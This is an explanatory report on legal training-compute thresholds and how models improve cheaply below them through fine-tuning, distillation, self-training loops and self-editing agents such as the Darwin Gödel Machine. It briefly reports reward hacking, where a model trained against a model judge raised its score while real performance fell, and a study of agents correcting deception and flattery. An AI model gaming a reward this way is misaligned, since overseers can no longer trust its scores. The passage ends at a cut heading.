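# Training-Compute Thresholds and AI Self-Improvement Through Fine-Tuning and Inference

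## What training-compute thresholds count, and how a model can improve below them

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in law. A developer that uses more than that number to train an AI model takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. Developers below the threshold have few or none of these duties. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

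Most of the models near those thresholds are large language models. A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. Training adjusts the weights to improve those predictions. Most of the training is pre-training, one long run over a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model, either on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, which has the model make attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model, while others publish the weights as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify.

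### Counting the operations

The thresholds are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A FLOP count measures total computation, though people often confuse it with speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) compares it to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that speed, one A100 would take roughly 53,000 weeks to reach the European threshold. It would take longer in practice, because real training runs never reach the rated speed.

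Nobody needs to watch the chips to get a decent figure. The usual estimate goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, a model uses each of its N weights about once, in one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through the model costs about 2N operations. Training needs a second pass, backward through the network, to work out how each weight should change, and that costs about twice as much again. The sum is 6N per token. For D training tokens:

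- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N per token

The estimate is approximate. Kaplan and colleagues left the tables that encode vocabulary and word position out of N, while the later Chinchilla study counted every parameter, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. The difference is slight for a model with hundreds of billions of weights. The formula also omits some computation that grows with the length of the input, which matters for very long documents. For mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only part of the network, N should be the number of weights used to process each token.

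Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure that Meta reported and that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists. That is almost four times the European threshold and 38 percent of the American one. To reach 10^26 FLOP, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens. The paper also lists DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that is still below the American threshold.

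Inference takes less compute per token than training. Llama 3.1-405B uses 8.1 × 10^11 operations per token, so a thousand-token answer takes less than 10^15, ten orders of magnitude below the European threshold. Dividing training compute (6ND) by inference compute per token (2N) gives 3D, so total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or about 47 trillion for this model. Pistillo and colleagues write that for widely used systems, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

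### The lines now in law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. Companies had to notify the US government when they were developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to report their security measures and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that states continued to use the 10^26 figure.

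| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Revoked |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

All of these are absolute thresholds, or fixed numbers of operations. The three state definitions are nearly identical. They appear in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) (a copy of the statute in a public archive of AI laws), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws cover "foundation models", which learn from broad data and can do many kinds of task, and reserve their heavier duties for companies with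 more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Older summaries of the New York law can mislead because its first version also required that a model cost more than $100 million in compute. Legislators dropped that test in the amendment of March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Under the European rule, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The European Commission can also put a model in that class on other grounds, such as its number of users. The state laws classify foundation models by the number of operations alone.

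### Why compute

The case for compute starts from scaling laws, which relate the resources used in training to the quality of the resulting model. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, its average error in predicting the next token in text it had not seen. Loss fell as a power law in compute (C), in proportion to C^−0.05, provided that the developer divided the compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 percent, and some of the trends they measured held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

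Loss matters for regulation because models with lower loss tend to be able to do more, though their abilities improve much less smoothly than loss does. Pistillo and colleagues recount that while OpenAI was developing GPT-3, the early models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute is therefore a fair guide to a model's general level but a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear.

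Compute thresholds also have administrative advantages. A developer can work out 6ND before the run begins, because it has to plan the size of the model and the data anyway, so legal duties can apply before a dangerous model exists. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Compute also tracks spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, using a chip rental price they admit is optimistic, and few university groups or start-ups spend that much on a single run. California's SB 53 includes some of this reasoning. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must advise on whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it.

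Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" because it correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these three links is tight. They therefore argue that compute should serve only as a first filter. Models that cross the threshold get closer scrutiny through notification and testing, and the test results then determine which precautions the developer must take. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) take a similar view in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, calling thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

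Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training compute, so there is no evidence for what a combined total would predict. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and the largest share they knew of was 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. Many different people also fine-tune the same model many times, so requiring them to recount and report after each round would overwhelm everyone involved. The EU and the three states nevertheless each count some later training, on differing terms.

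The second of those reasons also limits what counting fine-tuning can achieve. If fine-tuning adds 1 percent to the total, including it hardly changes the number, however much the fine-tuning changed the model.

### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thinks the link between compute and risk is too unstable to base a law on. She notes that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. Small models also keep overtaking big ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily score among models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years, and Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

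The leaderboard shows that a model's size is a bad guide to its ability, but it shows less about training compute. Compute is estimated as 6ND, which depends on the number of training tokens (D) as well as the number of parameters (N), so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little.

Hooker's stronger argument is that many techniques improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training FLOP. Developers can let it reason at length before answering, draw many answers and keep the best, connect it to a search engine, or give it whole books to read along with the question. They can also use distillation, training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. She cites an estimate that some techniques of this kind improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

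Heim and Koessler cite the same estimate, from a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, so the two sides disagree less about the facts than about how to respond to them. At the top of the estimated range, a model trained with half the compute of the European threshold would perform like one trained at the American threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should set the threshold with fully enhanced systems in mind, and could leave a safety margin of about an order of magnitude. They also think a small model is unlikely to overtake one pre-trained with far more compute, because enhancements are available to everyone and some work better on larger models.

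That last argument is reassuring if the worry is about whichever model is the most capable in the world, but much less so if it is about a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon. A model can reach a fixed level while remaining well behind the leaders. California's legislators seem to have recognized this, because they wrote in SB 53's findings that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

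Using a compute threshold as a first filter rather than a full test works well enough when a harmless model crosses it. The developer does some testing, shows the results and, at least in Europe, can ask for an exemption. But a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the better tests, because they come after the filter. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to fine-tune a model and try other enhancements before judging it, a process called elicitation that aims to bring out everything the model can do. This is sensible, but under their scheme only models above the threshold are sure to be tested this way.

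Both kinds of mistake will probably grow if the threshold stays fixed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, which would mean a lot of testing to supervise. Meanwhile, better techniques raise what a model below the threshold can do. Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that moves each year to a set percentile of new models, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. A moving threshold would help limit how many models exceed it, but it wouldn't catch a small model that somebody improved after its release unless the other measures in the index detected the improvement.

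### Three routes to a better model

Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game because, with a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute gets a worse model. This is true for a developer who trains a model from scratch. But someone who downloads Llama 3.1-405B starts with a model that Meta trained using 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and can improve it by changing the weights, changing the software around them, or using more computation for each answer. Only changing the weights uses training compute.

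Fine-tuning Llama 3.1-405B on another billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^21 operations by the 6N rule, about 0.006 percent of the compute Meta used to train it. This added compute is the modification compute. Cumulative compute is the sum of the original training and all later modifications along a model's ancestry. The statute determines whether a developer who modifies the model is responsible for the cumulative compute or only for the compute they added.

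Other ways of making a derivative model, meaning one built from an earlier model, are harder to classify under compute thresholds. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1-405B generate a billion tokens of worked solutions and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the solutions is inference and takes 8.1 × 10^20 operations, and the training takes 4.8 × 10^19. Together they come to less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold, while the far larger amount of compute used to train Llama is still attributed to Meta. Merging takes even less compute. Averaging the weights of two models of the same shape takes one addition and one multiplication per weight, or 2N operations for N weights, the same as generating a single token. Hooker points out that existing rules don't specify whether the count for a combination of models should cover only the final model or everything that went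 into it.

A scaffold is the code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that turn it into an agent, a program that can carry out a task over many steps. It may let the model run code and read the error messages, keep notes, or hand parts of a job to copies of itself. Improving the scaffold can make the whole system much more capable without changing the model's weights or adding to its training compute. Heim and Koessler use "model" to mean only the weights and source code, and count everything else, including the scaffold, as part of the "system".

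Extra compute used at inference also doesn't add to the training-compute count. A user can generate 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each from Llama 3.1-405B and keep the best, using about 8 × 10^16 operations. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU, US and British thresholds and found that none attaches any obligation to inference. Extra inference can substitute for training only to a limited extent, but the legal position doesn't depend on that limit.

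Any of these routes can become a self-improvement loop, in which an AI system's output changes its weights, its scaffold or its search method (how it generates and picks among candidate answers), and the changed system runs the next round. Suppose that in each round Llama 3.1-405B writes a billion tokens of attempted solutions, a checking program keeps the best tenth, and the model trains on those. Writing the solutions takes 8.1 × 10^20 operations and training on them takes 2.4 × 10^20. Inference is therefore more than three-quarters of the computation, and a regulator must first decide whether inference that produces training data counts as training. If it does, and Meta's original training run is also included, the model crosses 10^26 operations after about 59,000 rounds. If only the weight updates are added to Meta's run, it takes about 255,000 rounds. A loop that changes only the scaffold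 adds nothing to the total, however many rounds it runs.

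## Fine-tuning an open-weight model: s1, DeepSeek-R1 and models that train themselves

In early 2025, researchers, many of them at Stanford and the University of Washington, made an open-weight model much better at competition mathematics with 26 minutes of training on 16 Nvidia H100 chips (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, *s1*, 2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 worked examples and called the result s1-32B.

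The examples came to 4.7 million tokens, and the model went through them five times, for 23.5 million tokens in all. By the 6ND rule, training took 6 × 32 billion × 23.5 million, or 4.5 × 10^18, operations. As a rough check, 16 H100 chips ran for 26 minutes, or about 7 chip-hours. At their rated speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second each, they would have performed 2.5 × 10^19 operations. Real runs fall well short of rated speed, so the two figures are consistent, and 10^19 is a reasonable round estimate.

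Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, so the original training of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold. The fine-tuning added about 1/770,000 of that amount. Rounding the model's size to the nearest billion parameters can change the estimate by thousands of times more than the fine-tuning did.

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | With forced extra reasoning |
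|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems from a US high-school contest) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (500 competition problems) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

In the last column, the software also intervenes at inference. When the model generates the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces it with the word "Wait". The model then continues reasoning and sometimes finds its own mistake.

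The large AIME gain comes from only seven more problems, 15 solved instead of 8. MATH500 is firmer evidence, with 43 more problems solved out of 500. On the 2025 AIME, held after the model's release, s1-32B solved only 26.7 percent without the trick. The 2025 exam may have been harder, or some of the 2024 problems may have been in the models' training data.

### Where the thousand examples came from

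Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then selected from the rest to cover many subjects and favor long chains of reasoning. s1 was therefore distilled from a stronger model. Gemini must have produced more than 200 million tokens, but Google has not published the model's size, so outsiders can't calculate how many operations that took.

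Only 53.6 percent of the final examples end in a correct answer, which suggests that Qwen learned a way of working (trying something, checking it, backtracking) more than new mathematics. The choice of teacher also mattered. A week after the release, the group regenerated the reasoning with DeepSeek-R1 and repeated the training, and the score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent.

The comparisons between datasets pose the biggest problem for regulating fine-tuning by its compute. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on 1,000 examples picked at random, and the model solved 36.7 percent of the 2024 AIME, compared with 50 percent after training on the 1,000 chosen examples. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, 56 times as many as training on the chosen 1,000, and the scores were statistically indistinguishable. Scaling laws give some grounds for using pre-training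 compute to predict what a model can do, but fine-tuning compute predicted very little in these experiments.

### What DeepSeek spent on R1

A developer can also get large gains without relying on a stronger model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did this by applying reinforcement learning to its own open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3. It described the work in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* later published.

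The first product was R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program then compared the final answer with the known one or, for coding problems, ran the code against tests, and gave each answer a reward r. Answers in the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. The training method, called GRPO, turned each reward into an "advantage":

- A = (r − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

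If 4 of the 16 answers are right and the rewards are 1 or 0, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps with 32 questions in each, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. This stage used no worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, with one try per problem, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

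R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and built R1 in several stages, using cleaned-up solutions from R1-Zero, more reinforcement learning, and about 800,000 further examples. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same exam, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model of the time.

DeepSeek's two published cost tables, in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and the R1 paper, are easy to compare because both are based on Nvidia's H800 chip and an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

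| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost | Share of V3's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, full training | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | 100% |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.6% |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |
| R1, all stages | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.3% |

Neither total includes failed or preparatory experiments, such as the trials on a 30-billion-parameter model that preceded R1.

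Legal thresholds are set in operations, though, and converting hours into operations is harder here than for s1. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9 × 10^24, using its own formulas. If R1's training used as many operations per hour as V3's, it took 1.7 × 10^23 operations.

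That is probably too high. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers one token at a time, and chips do less arithmetic per hour that way. If all of R1-Zero's answers had run to the maximum length DeepSeek allowed, generating them would take 2N operations per token and training on them 6N, for a total of 6.3 × 10^22. R1-Zero's share of the chip-hours would imply 1.2 × 10^23, about twice as many. The formula leaves out some extra work on very long texts, but most answers must have been well short of the limit. R1 seems to have taken 5 percent of V3's chip-hours and perhaps 1 or 2 percent of its operations.

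Either way, training V3 and R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in total. R1 therefore matched o1 in mathematics with roughly a third of the compute set by the European threshold, even with every stage counted.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* treats fine-tuning as too minor to count until it reaches 15 percent of the original training compute, because fine-tuning mostly adjusts general abilities rather than raising them, and a gain of about 2 percent becomes statistically significant at 14.4 percent of that compute. R1's results are consistent with this on some tests. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, it scored 90.8, compared with 88.5 for the ordinary chat version of V3. But on the 2024 AIME it scored 79.8, compared with 39.2 for V3, which is too large a gain to count as an adjustment.

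Once R1 existed, others could get much of its ability with far less compute. DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, two or three passes through 4.3 billion tokens took between 1.7 × 10^21 and 2.5 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.1 percent of the compute used in Qwen's original training. DeepSeek reported that this model scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, though a later table in *s1* lists 58.3 percent.

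The chat version of V3 was also trained on outputs from an R1-series model, and DeepSeek found that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include them on purpose. This overlap makes it hard to trace which models a given model learned from, which is a separate question from how the law treats distillation.

### Models that make their own training material

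Both s1 and R1 depended on people to choose the questions. Several research groups have tried to hand over more of the job to the model. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL in which a model writes its own study notes and learns, by trial and error, to write notes that teach it more. In their main experiment, they wanted Qwen2.5-7B to absorb short passages of text well enough to answer questions with the passage out of sight. One round went like this:

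1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. It does this five times for each of 50 passages.
2. For each list, the software makes a temporary version of the model and fine-tunes it on that list. It uses LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.
3. Each temporary version answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
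4. The software picks the list that produced the best score for each passage, and trains the original model to write lists like those.
5. The improved model starts the next round.

Without any training on a passage, the model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5 percent. Adding the model's own notes, before any rounds of the loop, raised it to 39.7 percent. After two rounds it was 47.0 percent, slightly above the 46.3 percent that the same model reached with notes from OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4.1. The loop helped less when the model had to absorb 200 passages at once, raising the score from 41.0 percent with notes written before the loop to 43.8 percent with notes written after it.

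The gains levelled off in later rounds. Zweiger and colleagues think the model had quickly settled on a style of note that breaks a passage into simple facts, which left little for further rounds to improve. They also found that as the model absorbed one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell.

A second experiment tested SEAL on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model choosing its own training settings. The success rate rose from 20 percent before reinforcement learning to 72.5 percent after it. However, the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

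SEAL uses little compute. Two rounds involve 500 temporary versions of the model, each taking 30 to 45 seconds to train and test. If each version kept a single H100 busy at its rated speed for 45 seconds, the total would be about 2.3 × 10^19 operations, though the real figure was probably lower. Nearly all of this compute went into versions that the software discarded. Anyone writing a rule about the compute "used to train" a model would have to decide whether those operations count toward the final model.

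The loop also depended on people, who had written the questions and answers that came with every passage. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removes this dependence by running code to produce and check the answers. One model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input. Software runs the program and discards it if it fails, is unsafe or gives inconsistent results; otherwise, it records the output. This yields three types of puzzle: predict the output from the program and input, find an input that produces the output, or reconstruct the program from examples. As solver, the model attempts the puzzles, and training improves it in both roles.

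More recent systems extend the idea beyond code. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer and a solver start as copies of the same model, and a search engine provides outside information. As the solver improves, the proposer gets a smaller reward for easy questions, so the questions get harder. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, defines a self-edit as any executable procedure a system uses to modify itself, including changes to its scaffold, but its experiments change only training data and settings.

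A known weakness of using a model as the judge in a training loop is that the model being trained can learn to score higher without doing the task better. DeepSeek saw this while training R1, when the score from a reward model kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek responded by using that kind of reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Self-training should therefore work best in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer, and there is less evidence of large gains in other areas.

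AI systems can also design the training themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested whether AI agents could fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and flattering the user. The agents proposed fine-tuning methods and data. Their best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving general ability, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse. The comparison may not have been quite fair, because the humans submitted one-shot methods, but starting the agents off with human ideas did not improve their results.

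This was safety work, and the agents modified other models rather than themselves, but the method isn't limited to safety. An agent that can search for a fine-tuning recipe that improves a model's score on a deception benchmark can presumably do the same for a chemistry benchmark, and the search is mostly inference.

### Measuring the gain in units of compute

Fine-tuning and other modifications that take little compute may improve a model as much as a much larger training run would. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a measure of this improvement called compute-equivalent gain. It compares the modified model with unmodified models from the same family, which are trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. If the modified model was originally trained with compute C, and an unmodified model would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is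 C′ / C.

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" estimates that most of the techniques it surveys improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20. A gain of 5 would make Qwen2.5-32B perform like a model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, well over the European threshold of 10^25. A gain of 20 would raise that to 7 × 10^25, and reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would require a gain of about 29.

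The measure can fail where it would be most useful. Muennighoff and colleagues chose the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model partly because, on mathematics, it generally matches or beats the 72-billion-parameter version, which took more than twice the compute to train. If more compute brings no improvement within the family, no point on the curve corresponds to s1's scores, and the gain is undefined. The result also depends on the test, since R1's gain over V3 would be modest on MMLU and enormous on the AIME.

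Newer figures are not much more precise. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that using an existing model to train another, through distillation and related methods, can save up to about ten times the compute. Enlarging a trained model instead of training a large one from scratch saves between 20 and 76 percent. The paper adds that these numbers come from experiments not designed to measure them. Such rough estimates may help a regulator set a safety margin, but they can't serve as a conversion rate for a particular modified model.

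### New ability, or ability the model already had

One could reply that none of this matters much, because fine-tuning only brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen could already reason because its training data contained a great deal of reasoning, and that their thousand examples "just" activated this ability. DeepSeek likewise concludes that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

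Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, and may even narrow the range of problems it can solve. They gave models many tries at each problem and counted it as solved if any try succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with a single try, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when given hundreds. Researchers at Nvidia answered that these training runs were too short. After much longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that the original never solved, however many tries it had.

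DeepSeek's formula helps explain why both results are plausible. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong and earn the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So reinforcement learning has to begin with problems that the model sometimes gets right, but which problems those are can change during training. The model may fail a problem every time at step 1 but solve it once in 16 tries by step 5,000, and from then on it can learn from that problem. A short run would mostly sharpen existing skills, while a long one has a better chance of building on them.

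For regulators, the dispute mainly affects who should test which models. If fine-tuning only brings out existing ability, evaluators can fine-tune a base model themselves to learn in advance roughly what its derivatives will do, and one careful round of testing covers thousands of them. If fine-tuning adds ability, that testing provides less assurance with each long training run someone does later.

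Small modifications can matter, including to someone with bad intentions, even if they only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. A model that finds the right answer once in 200 tries is useful to someone who can recognize that answer, which is easy for a contest problem with a known solution and much harder for a laboratory procedure. A model that is right most of the time is more useful to someone who can't check its answers. DeepSeek says in its safety statement that R1's better reasoning makes its answers to dangerous requests more workable, and that further fine-tuning of a public model can damage its safeguards.

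### How many repetitions would reach a threshold

The table below includes the original training, then adds the same modification repeatedly until the total reaches each threshold. It uses the higher estimates for SEAL and R1, and three passes through the data for the distilled model.

| Modification | Operations each time | Repetitions to reach 10^25 | Repetitions to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
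| s1 fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5 × 10^18 | 1.5 million | 21 million |
| SEAL, two rounds on Qwen2.5-7B | 2.3 × 10^19 | 410,000 | 4.4 million |
| Distilling R1 into Qwen2.5-32B | 2.5 × 10^21 | 2,600 | 39,000 |
| R1's training on DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 39 | 560 |

If a law counts only the compute used to modify a model, it would take 2.2 million repetitions of s1's fine-tuning, or 58 of R1's, to reach 10^25 FLOP.

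At $2 a chip-hour, one s1 run costs about $14, so 1.5 million runs would cost around $20 million. Repeating R1's training 39 times would cost about $11 million. A company could afford either, but it would have no reason to repeat the same training that many times. SEAL made most of its improvement in the first two rounds, and 56 times the compute did not clearly improve s1. A developer who wanted to keep improving a model would instead change the questions, the teacher or the checker. The 10^25 FLOP threshold leaves plenty of room for this, since DeepSeek could have used twice V3's entire training compute on further improvements without reaching it.

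The number of repetitions needed to cross a threshold also depends heavily on how much compute was used to train the base model. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations would cross the European threshold during a single repetition of R1's training, if the higher estimate of R1's compute is right. Llama 3.1-405B was already over that threshold when Meta released its weights.

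## An agent that rewrites its own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Fine-tuning always adds at least a little to a model's training compute, but rewriting the scaffold adds none. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that edited its own scaffold over 80 rounds. It solved 20 percent of a set of real programming problems at the start and 50 percent by the end, while the weights of its language model stayed frozen.

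### From proof to trial and error

The name goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003), which described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for changes. It could make a change only after proving that the change would improve it. Nobody knows how to prove this for a language-model agent. Even adding a tool for running tests may make an agent perform worse if its model isn't used to the tool. Later systems therefore try a change and measure the result.

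*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) was an early attempt with language models. It begins with a short program called an improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, and asks a language model for a better version. STOP then runs the improver on itself:

- I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model, which is the same in every round. The score û measures how well an improver improves programs for other tasks. STOP rewrote one short program, while the Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, rewrites a whole software project that can read, write and run code.

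### One round of the loop

The DGM starts from a deliberately simple agent with two tools. One runs commands and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. **Choosing a parent.** The software picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far. An agent's chance is proportional to s / (1 + n), where n is the number of working children it already has. The term s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) rises with α, the share of test problems the agent solves.
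2. **Finding a weakness.** OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a problem the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement, in the style of a feature request to a software team.
3. **Editing the code.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model inside it. The result is the child.
4. **Testing the child.** The child tries 10 benchmark problems. If it does well enough, it gets more, up to 200 for the best agents on one of the two benchmarks.
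5. **Returning it to the archive.** The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The formula in step 1 keeps the search from concentrating on one agent. An agent that solves half the problems has an s of 0.5, and one that solves 20 percent has an s of about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, so it is about as likely to be chosen as the weaker agent with none.

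The agents can't edit the archive rules or this formula. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, that makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too.

### What 80 rounds achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the search separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from Python projects, and hidden tests check whether the agent's repair works. Polyglot has 225 smaller exercises in six programming languages. The researchers also ran versions of the search with one part removed or changed, to see which parts mattered.

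| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, one bad edit damages every agent that follows, and the search made almost no progress. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where the improved agent makes the next edit, mattered less. On SWE-bench, the version in which the original agent made every edit still gained 19 of the full DGM's 30 points. The full DGM cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 for that version, so some of the remaining 11 points may come from the extra spending.

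The Polyglot score is somewhat inflated because the best agent was selected by its score on those same 50 problems. On all 225 problems, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvement seems repeatable, since three runs on the smaller set averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The edits were ordinary software engineering. One agent began replacing specific pieces of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and many later agents built on that change. Others viewed files a few lines at a time, or made several attempts at a problem and had a model pick the best. Making several attempts also uses more inference compute per problem, which accounts for part of the gain.

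Human engineers had already found much of what the DGM discovered. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that the same Claude model scored 49 percent on SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark the DGM used, in a simple scaffold with a command tool and a tool for editing files by replacing text. The DGM ran on a subset of the problems, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but its 30-point gain seems to come largely from replacing a bare scaffold with a decent one. A developer who starts with a good scaffold should expect a smaller gain.

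### Better searches, some with open weights

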